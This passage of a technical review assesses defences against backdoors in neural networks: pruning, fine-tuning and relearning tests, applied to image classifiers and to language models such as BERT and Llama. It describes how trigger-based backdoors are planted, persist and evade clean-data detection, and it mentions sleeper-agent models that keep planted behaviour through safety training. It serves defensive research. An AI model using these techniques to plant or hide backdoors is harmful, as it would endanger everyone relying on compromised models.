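The twins also revealed a problem with three of BackdoorBench's attacks, including WaNet. Training normally lowers the learning rate towards the end, which usually improves accuracy. These attacks' settings schedule the first reduction after 100 passes over the data, but training stops then, so the reduction never happens. The resulting networks are undertrained, and a defence that includes fine-tuning partly finishes their training.

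With these settings, which don't lower the learning rate, fine-pruning raised the accuracy of WaNet twins by 1.68 points. With a schedule that lowers the rate, it reduced their accuracy by 0.86 points. For BadNets, fine-pruning reduced accuracy by 1.05 points when the schedule lowered the learning rate and raised it by 1.95 points when it didn't. ANP, which doesn't retrain the network's weights, reduced the accuracy of the undertrained WaNet twins by 1.78 points even under the benchmark's favourable threshold rule.

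The defence effectiveness rating does not show such gains because it counts any rise in clean accuracy as zero. Xu and colleagues read in full 48 defence papers that cite BackdoorBench, and found that two based a claim of no accuracy loss mainly on results for these undertrained networks.

The twin's loss is also useful to someone who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost of a defence is

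(1 − p) × loss in the twin + p × loss in the backdoored network

Based on the figures in the table, fine-tuning is better than fine-pruning if p is below about 43%, and fine-pruning is better above that. Papers that test only backdoored networks report results for p = 1.

Abad and colleagues have already recommended running a defence on a clean network, but none of the six papers that introduced the main defences and the rating in this comparison contains such a test. The six include the papers on fine-pruning, ANP and BackdoorBench.

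### The effect of the clean-data budget

Fine-pruning reduces accuracy less when the defender has more clean data, so the amount of data can change how it compares with fine-tuning alone. Xu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, removing 30% of channels for fine-pruning. The accuracy losses in the table are for networks without a backdoor, and the removal counts are for matching networks with one.

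| Share of clean data | Accuracy lost, fine-pruning | Backdoors removed, fine-pruning | Accuracy lost, fine-tuning | Backdoors removed, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 points | 9 of 9 | 0.97 points | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 points | 10 of 10 | 0.72 points | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 points | 9 of 9 | −0.08 points | 10 of 10 |

With more clean data, fine-pruning lost less clean accuracy and fine-tuning removed more backdoors. With all the data, both methods removed every backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With 5% of the data, the amount BackdoorBench uses, fine-pruning still removed every backdoor in this set-up, but fine-tuning removed only one in ten. Comparing the methods at a single amount of clean data can therefore mislead readers about either one.

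The papers that introduced fine-pruning, ANP, NAD and Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs possible triggers, report headline accuracy losses of 0.2 to 3.6 points. On networks with no backdoor, changing only the amount of clean data moved fine-pruning's accuracy loss across that entire range. Accuracy losses are therefore not comparable between papers that used different amounts of clean data.

The amount of repair data also affects how much spare capacity a network appears to have. When Xu and colleagues pruned a clean ResNet-18 by 60% and repaired it with 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 27.8 points. When they used all the data, it fell by 1.1 points. Someone who allowed a one-point drop and repaired with 1% of the data would therefore conclude that the network needed far more of its capacity than someone who repaired with all of it.

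### Testing whether a backdoor is gone

An attack success rate near zero shows that the trigger no longer works, but parts of the backdoor may remain. Iwahana and colleagues saw fine-tuning bring the backdoor back in some networks, so parts of it had apparently remained there.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for such remnants by measuring how easily networks relearn a backdoor. They took networks that had passed the usual test after ANP or one of several fine-tuning defences, and trained each one briefly on a small set of clean images plus a few with the trigger. If a defence had removed everything related to the backdoor, the network should learn it no faster than a clean network would.

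Two networks served as comparisons. The first was trained without the backdoor. The second underwent "exact purification", which means fine-tuning on images that contain the real trigger but have correct labels. Defenders can't normally do that, but it shows whether a more lasting repair is possible.

After the extra training, attack success rose back to an average of about 82% in networks treated with ANP and about 85% in those treated with FST, a fine-tuning method. It stayed low in both comparison networks. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, attack success after exact purification was 1.3% before the extra training and 2.2% after it. The difference held across several datasets, architectures and poisoning rates.

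The backdoor was easy to relearn in networks treated with ANP, which suggests that ANP disabled it without removing all the weights that supported it. Fine-tuning defences had the same weakness, so the cause isn't specific to pruning.

Min and colleagues looked for an explanation by mixing the weights of each backdoored network with those of its repaired version:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × repaired weights

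The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored network at t = 0. As t fell from 1 to about 0.5, attack success rose above 20% for networks repaired with the ordinary defences, but was at most 2% for those repaired with exact purification. Exact purification kept attack success low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network.

They concluded that ordinary defences leave the network too close to the backdoored weights. To test this, they designed a fine-tuning method that moves the network further from those weights, using reconstructed triggers in place of the real one. After the same extra training, average attack success was 3.7% to 5.0% across the CIFAR-10 tests and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. An existing method that used the same reconstructed triggers but didn't move the network further away was much less resistant to relearning, which supports their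 explanation.

Min and colleagues also restored many backdoors without changing the repaired network's weights, by making further small changes to images that contained the trigger. This raised attack success by 66 points on average. It didn't work on clean networks, but that contrast is weaker evidence than the relearning test. They had designed the changes not to affect an exactly purified network, which also made the changes less likely to work on a clean one.

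The best additional control for a relearning test of pruning is an otherwise identical network that was never poisoned, given the same pruning. Pruning disturbs a network, which might make it learn any new pattern faster than an intact one. The removed neurons also have to stay at zero during the extra training, because otherwise the network could use them to rebuild the backdoor.

### A test of the unused-capacity explanation

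A fall in attack success after pruning doesn't show that removing unused capacity caused it. Fine-tuning may have done the work, or general damage to the network, or the loss of a few particular neurons. The following experiment would separate these possibilities:

1. **Train the networks.** Make at least ten backdoored networks and a never-poisoned twin for each. Check that the backdoor works before pruning. In three of the 11 WaNet runs by Xu and colleagues, attack success was only 37% to 75% before any defence.
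2. **Decide how much to prune.** Rank neurons by their activity on clean images and set the number to remove from clean accuracy alone. Fix both rules before anyone measures attack success.
3. **Prune at random for comparison.** Remove the same number of neurons from the same layers at random, and repeat this many times. In a second version, stop random pruning when clean accuracy has fallen as far as it did in step 2.
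4. **Separate idle neurons from backdoor neurons.** The experimenters have the trigger, so they can calculate each neuron's trigger-activated change . In one copy of the network, remove the idle neurons but keep those that respond strongly to the trigger. In another, remove only the ones that respond to the trigger.
5. **Measure fine-tuning separately.** Record attack success before any fine-tuning. Then fine-tune every version for the same time on the same clean data, including one that has lost no neurons.
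6. **Test relearning.** Train the pruned network and its pruned twin on the same small set containing the trigger, with the removed neurons held at zero.

Random pruning is a necessary control because it can break a backdoor by chance. Suppose a backdoor uses 30 neurons and fails if it loses any one of them. Removing a random 20% of the network's neurons would break it with a probability of 1 − 0.8³⁰, or about 99.9%. If the backdoor failed only when all 30 were removed, random pruning would almost never break it. The second version of random pruning accounts for damage to the whole network, which may stop it from responding properly to any input, including the trigger.

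The original toy network illustrates the pruning comparisons. Of its two idle neurons, h3 carries the backdoor and h4 never fires. Attack success is measured on the three triggered inputs whose correct answer is 0.

| Neurons removed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two least active, h3 and h4 | 100% | 0% |
| Two at random, average over all six pairs | 96% | 50% |
| Idle but unresponsive to the trigger, h4 | 100% | 100% |
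| Responsive to the trigger, h3 | 100% | 0% |

Pruning by activity does better than random pruning, so the ranking helps. But removing h3 alone stops the backdoor, and removing h4 leaves it intact. The backdoor disappeared because it happened to use h3, one of the idle neurons, and removing the other idle capacity contributed nothing.

The relearning test checks the stronger claim that pruning leaves no room for a backdoor. If the pruned network can learn the backdoor again without losing clean accuracy, it still had room, however slowly it learns. If it learns the backdoor faster than the pruned twin does, that suggests part of the original backdoor survived. Even the toy network has room after pruning leaves only h2, because giving that neuron a weight of 2 on t would create a backdoor.

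## Pruning backdoored language models

Most of the experiments so far tested backdoors in image classifiers. Language models offer a further reason to remove backdoor components directly, since more training may leave the backdoor in place. *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) described models that kept a planted behaviour through safety training, which is meant to make a model behave acceptably. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, according to the summary of that paper in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026).

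### What changes from image classifiers

Fine-pruning looks for neurons that output zero on clean inputs, and most current language models have few of these. Their layers of ordinary neurons are usually gated. Each neuron calculates two totals from the same inputs, a gate g and a signal u, and outputs

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Like GELU, SiLU is smooth and rarely exactly zero. The neuron's output can also be negative. Suppose a neuron's gate is 2 before SiLU on two inputs, and its signal is 3 on the first and −3 on the second. It outputs about 5.3 and −5.3, so its average activation is zero even though it is strongly active both times. A defender would have to average the absolute values instead.

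Smooth activations also weaken the argument that fine-tuning can't change dormant backdoor neurons, because a nearly inactive SiLU neuron usually still has a small gradient.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reports an early test of fine-pruning on language models. Removing a few dormant neurons lowered clean accuracy but left the triggers working. Removing more neurons severely damaged both the model and the backdoor.

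Pruning can also remove whole attention heads, but a model has far fewer heads than neurons. BERT-base, an early language model that people mostly adapt to classify text, has only 144. Each head is a larger piece of the network than a neuron, so pruning one is more likely to remove something the task needs.

Attack success is also harder to measure in language models than in classifiers. A classifier either gives the attacker's label or doesn't, but a language model writes free text, which another model usually has to judge. If the backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests, a model badly damaged by pruning can appear free of the backdoor because it no longer writes a usable answer to anything.

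No single score can rule out such damage. Li, Han and colleagues applied Wanda, the pruning criterion based on weight and input size, to backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on a conversation test fell from 7.9 to 7.0 out of ten, but the share of programming problems solved fell from 49% to 2%. The attack alone left one of their Gemma-2-9B models with a similar gap. Before any defence, it scored 7.7 for conversation but solved only 1% of the programming problems.

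### Attention heads in BERT

To classify a text, BERT gathers information in a special position at the start, and the classifier uses that information to choose a label. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes how a trigger word can "hijack" some attention heads, drawing almost all of their attention to itself. Pruning these heads improved accuracy on triggered texts, but finding them this way requires knowing the trigger.

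Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for a way to find the heads with clean text only. Their method, PURE, measures how unevenly each head spreads the attention of the special position over the n positions in a text:

variance = sum of (attention to each position − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

The variance is zero if the attention is perfectly even and 1/n if it all goes to one position. With 256 positions, the maximum is about 0.0039.

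In a pilot experiment, Zhao and colleagues inserted the rare words "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" into half of the negative film reviews in a training set and relabelled those reviews as positive. They trained BERT on the result, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, as a user who had downloaded the model would. One attention head in the last layer had a variance above 0.0035 on reviews containing the trigger words but below 0.0005 on clean ones. Several other heads in that layer behaved similarly.

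PURE fine-tunes the downloaded model on clean data, then uses the prune-and-validate loop to choose which attention heads to remove. It starts with the heads that have the lowest average variance on clean texts, which are the attention equivalent of dormant neurons. After choosing the heads, it goes back to the downloaded model, removes the same heads and fine-tunes it with a penalty on concentrated attention.

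Zhao and colleagues added the penalty because pruning alone was not enough. The accuracy threshold can stop the loop before it removes every head that responds to the trigger. Other heads are active on both clean and triggered text. One head attended mostly to the word "bad" in a clean sentence but switched to "bb" when the trigger was present. Low variance on clean text can't identify such a head, and removing it could harm the classifier.

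### Triggers based on syntax and style

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested PURE and six other ways of pruning heads against triggers that don't depend on a particular word. One attack rewrites a sentence in a rare grammatical pattern, with a subordinate clause, a comma and then the main clause. The other rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The model was again BERT, and the task was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

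The training set had 60,570 clean sentences, the validation set 872 and the test set 6,730. The label flip rate, which measures attack success, is the share of negative sentences that the model labels positive after the attacker has rewritten them. The table shows seven of the ten methods compared. Ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with a higher learning rate remove no heads.

| Method | Label flips, syntax | Clean accuracy, syntax | Label flips, style | Clean accuracy, style |
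|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7% | 91.9% | 35.4% | 92.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 91.5% | 28.2% | 91.3% |
| PURE | 34.5% | 91.6% | 29.5% | 91.7% |
| Pruning by gradient size | 31.7% | 91.6% | 30.3% | 91.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 92.7% | 28.1% | 92.8% |
| Pruning by uncertainty | 37.4% | 92.6% | 29.5% | 92.6% |
| Random pruning, several models combined | 37.5% | 92.4% | 32.3% | 92.6% |

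Pruning by gradient size did best against the syntactic trigger, lowering label flips by ten points. It removes the attention heads for which the loss on clean data has the smallest gradient, then fine-tunes the model. But fine-tuning with a learning rate 2.5 times as high lowered label flips by more than eight points without removing any heads. The 1.6-point difference is smaller than the ±3.9-point spread that Chapagain and colleagues report for the higher learning rate.

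The best pruning method against the stylistic trigger used reinforcement learning, which here means choosing heads partly at random and partly by lowest variance. Its label flip rate was almost the same as the higher learning rate's, but it kept 1.5 points more clean accuracy. A defender wouldn't know which kind of trigger to expect, so the average over both attacks also matters. The higher learning rate had the lowest average label flip rate of all the methods, at 30.8%, followed by gradient pruning at 31.0%.

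The comparison with random pruning suggests that the choice of heads matters somewhat, at least for the syntactic trigger. Random pruning is an imperfect control, though, because it combined several pruned models, while the other methods each used one.

Chapagain and colleagues followed PURE in stopping pruning when validation accuracy fell below 85%. They also defended this threshold by showing that lowering it from 95% to 85% reduced label flips, but a defender without the trigger couldn't measure label flips.

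Even a perfect defence wouldn't bring label flips to zero. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained BERT on clean film-review sentences and tested it on sentences rewritten with a syntactic trigger. Although the model had never been poisoned, it gave the attacker's label to 25.5% of them, compared with 8.9% for a simple inserted-word trigger. The rewriting can produce odd sentences that the model misclassifies, or change the meaning so much that the attacker's label becomes correct.

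If the same floor applied in the experiment by Chapagain and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning would leave the syntactic backdoor about 16 points above it, the higher learning rate about 8 and gradient pruning about 6. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two set-ups differ. It doesn't work for the stylistic trigger, because the never-poisoned BERT models of Shen and colleagues gave the attacker's label to about 79% to 85% of restyled sentences, far more than even the undefended model did in Chapagain and colleagues' experiment.

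*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) classifies attention heads as safe or suspicious by their importance and similarity. It then repairs the model by aligning heads with each other and fine-tuning individual heads, so suspicious heads are not necessarily discarded.

### General pruning of models that write text

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested pruning on more recent models. Their benchmark contains roughly 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, some of the backdoors make the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and others make its replies strongly negative in tone. The triggers include the word "pls", a statement that the year is 2027, and mentions of Joe Biden.

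Hughes and colleagues expected pruning to harm backdoors more than general ability. They reasoned that models learn general skills from large amounts of varied text and may store them redundantly, while a short round of fine-tuning might create a small, separate circuit for the backdoor. They removed 10%, 50% or 90% of the attention heads, layers of ordinary neurons, or individual weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

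MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 0.25. The unpruned models scored about 0.58, or 0.33 above chance. A model that falls to 0.44 keeps 76% of its score but only 58% of its score above chance. The table uses the score above chance. Hughes and colleagues do not report relative falls, so both columns are calculated from the paper's rounded results at 50% pruning.

| Backdoor | What they removed | Attack success, before and after | Relative fall in attack success | MMLU after | Relative fall in MMLU above chance |
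|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Attention heads | 21%, 10% | 52% | 0.43–0.45 | 39–45% |
| Refusal suppression | Layers of neurons | 21%, 7% | 67% | 0.43–0.45 | 39–45% |
| Refusal suppression | Single weights across the model | 21%, 2% | 90% | 0.30 | 85% |
| Negative sentiment | Heads or layers of neurons | 46%, 26% | 43% | 0.44 | 42% |

Removing heads or layers reduced refusal suppression somewhat more than general ability. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that the refusal backdoors occupy a sparser circuit than the knowledge that MMLU tests. With the sentiment backdoors, pruning reduced the backdoor behavior and general ability almost equally, so they conclude that these backdoors are at least as widely distributed as general ability. Removing individual weights nearly eliminated refusal suppression, but it also removed most of the model's measurable knowledge.

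The results without the trigger make the refusal finding less certain. For the strongest refusal backdoor in each of the six models, compliance with harmful requests without the trigger ranged from 0% to 45%, averaging 15.5%. If the rate was similar across all the models that were pruned, only about 5 of the 21 percentage points of attack success came from the trigger. The pruned models' rates of 7% and 10% would then be below the original untriggered rate. Removing the backdoor alone wouldn't explain that, so pruning would also have to have made the models refuse more often or write less usable answers.

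The sentiment results don't have this problem before pruning, because only 1% to 3% of replies without the trigger were strongly negative. But the results at 90% pruning are hard to interpret, because attack success rose to between 61% and 81% while MMLU fell to 0.24, the level of guessing. Hughes and colleagues write that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger, but the judge, itself a language model, may have classified broken text as negative. The rise in attack success on heavily pruned object detectors probably had a similar cause.

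Measuring the pruned models' sentiment rates without the trigger would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports untriggered rates only for unpruned models. It also doesn't report separate results for random weight removal, one of the five pruning methods.

The two kinds of backdoor also differed in strength before pruning, with average success rates of 21% and 46%. A weakly planted backdoor may be easier to disrupt wherever it is located. Success rates also varied between models, and even the strongest sentiment backdoors worked only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

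### Damping neurons that react to a trigger

ToxScreen's pruning methods didn't use the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues used a method called DeCNIP, which first searches for a string of text that makes the model answer harmful requests. It then compares average activations on three sets of prompts:

- harmful requests with the string
- harmful requests without it
- ordinary harmless requests

The average of the last two sets is the neuron's normal level. DeCNIP selects a neuron if the string raises its activation by more than a fixed amount and more than a fixed percentage, or if the activation changes sign and moves by more than that fixed amount. It applies the test to the outputs of all three weight matrices in a gated layer and counts each output as a neuron. Gate outputs can qualify only under the first condition.

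For Llama-3.1-8B, the set amount is 1.5 and the percentage is 25%. A neuron that goes from 2 to 4 qualifies because it rises by 2, or 100%. One that goes from 10 to 12 also rises by 2, but it doesn't qualify because that is only 20%. A change from −1 to 1 qualifies under the sign rule.

DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1, which Li, Han and colleagues call damping, rather than setting the neurons to zero. On average, this affected about 0.1% of the neurons.

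They tested the method on five models with four attacks each. The table shows average attack success on 712 harmful requests and the share of programming problems solved. The DeCNIP attack success figures are for the attackers' original triggers.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Wanda | PURE | DeCNIP | Problems solved, no defence | Wanda | PURE | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
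| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 10.5% | 11.3% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 58.9% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 14.4% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 19.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 30.8% | 1.5% | 74.8% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.5% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 80.8% | 39.2% | 16.1% | 79.2% |

DeCNIP reduced average attack success from 65.2% to 2.5%, with little loss of coding ability. For the strings found by the search, attack success fell to 2.9%. On Llama-2-70B, a much larger model, DeCNIP reduced attack success from 56.5% to 7.3%.

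The comparison also shows that general damage can look like backdoor removal. Wanda and PURE both lowered attack success substantially on the Llama and Qwen models, but they destroyed much of the models' coding ability too. On Gemma-2-9B, where Wanda did little damage, it hardly affected the backdoor. PURE was designed for classifiers such as BERT, so its poor results here don't show that it fails on those.

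Some of the paper's other results look unreliable. In 12 of 20 comparisons, PURE's score for everyday dialogue is identical to that of quantization, a defence that stores weights at lower precision. This is probably a copying error. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on the detected strings after DeCNIP is also 2.1% in the detailed results but 0.01% in the summary.

### The need for a working trigger

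DeCNIP needs a string that triggers the backdoor before it can compare activations. In the experiments, the search accepted a string only if it reached 90% of the original trigger's success rate. Setting this threshold requires the original trigger, as does setting BackdoorBench's thresholds for ANP.

The strings it found were mostly garbled text with no clear relation to the original triggers. They may be general jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried three similar gradient-based searches on their backdoored models. All three produced general jailbreak strings, and none recovered a planted trigger.

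Damping the neurons that DeCNIP found using its strings still disabled the original triggers. A jailbreak and a refusal backdoor may depend on some of the same neurons, since both have to prevent a refusal. If so, the defence would be useful even without the true trigger. But all four attacks in the test, including the one named after *Sleeper Agents*, were meant to make the model answer harmful requests. A search for strings that produce harmful answers might find nothing useful against a backdoor that changes the tone of replies or inserts errors into code.

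It is also unclear how much of the attack success was due to the triggers. In a preliminary experiment, Li, Han and colleagues planted backdoors using 50 harmful requests, all with the trigger added. Fragments of the triggers also worked. In Llama-2-7B, "BadMagic" succeeded 70% of the time and "gic" alone 32%. They conclude that the exact form of the trigger matters little. But they report no success rate for requests without any trigger, so the model may have become more willing to answer harmful requests with or without one. Hughes and colleagues guarded against this by also training on the same harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.

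Li, Han and colleagues also don't report a relearning test. Damping may be especially easy to reverse because it shrinks each affected weight to a tenth of its original size rather than removing it.

### Which backdoors are localised

DeCNIP's results support the claim that a backdoor is localised in the sense that changing a few neurons disables it, but not in the stronger sense that it has neurons of its own. For one of the four attacks, Li, Han and colleagues varied the factor by which they multiplied the selected neurons' weights. A factor of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and 0 removes them completely.

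| Factor | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, problems solved | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Qwen3-8B, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 48.9% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 79.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 4.7% | 79.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Completely removing about one neuron in a thousand left both models almost unable to write working code. Gemma-2-9B's score on the same problems fell from 60.4% to 1.6%. The selected neurons are therefore essential to ordinary tasks. The backdoor fails at a factor of 0.1 because it needs a stronger signal from these neurons than coding does.

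DeCNIP's selection rule may explain the overlap. Li, Han and colleagues found that a trigger makes the model's activations on a harmful request resemble those on a harmless one. Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on harmless requests and 0 on harmful ones, so its normal level is 2. If the trigger raises it to 4 on a harmful request, DeCNIP selects it, even though 4 is its usual output on harmless requests.

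Refusal suppression has the best evidence of localisation in the first sense. This is plausible, because the backdoor only has to stop the model from refusing, and the model can already write the answer. A negative-sentiment backdoor affects the wording of a whole reply, and in ToxScreen it was no easier to remove than general knowledge. ToxScreen also includes backdoors that make the model misclassify harmful requests as safe or criticise one particular person, but reports no pruning results for them.

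Whether pruning removes a backdoor probably also depends on the trigger. In BERT, a few heads in the last layer can focus on a rare trigger word, and a defender can remove those heads. A grammatical pattern or a style is spread over the whole sentence, so it may not depend on such heads. That would be consistent with head pruning doing only slightly better than a higher learning rate in the tests by Chapagain and colleagues.

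A trigger based on meaning can also use concepts the model already has. When Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor triggered by phrases that refer to Joe Biden, the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, with success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently connected the behaviour to prominent American politicians in general. Removing the neurons that recognise this trigger could therefore damage the model's knowledge of politics.

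Attackers can also try to keep a backdoor from changing how the model processes clean text. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with a penalty for differing from the original model on clean inputs, in their outputs and in the activations of the first half of their layers. With this penalty, refusal suppression succeeded about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% for similar models trained without it. Sentiment backdoors still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter runs, where training ruined the model. A pruning criterion based only on clean activations would rank neurons in the first half of the layers much as it would in the original model, so the ranking would show little sign of the backdoor.
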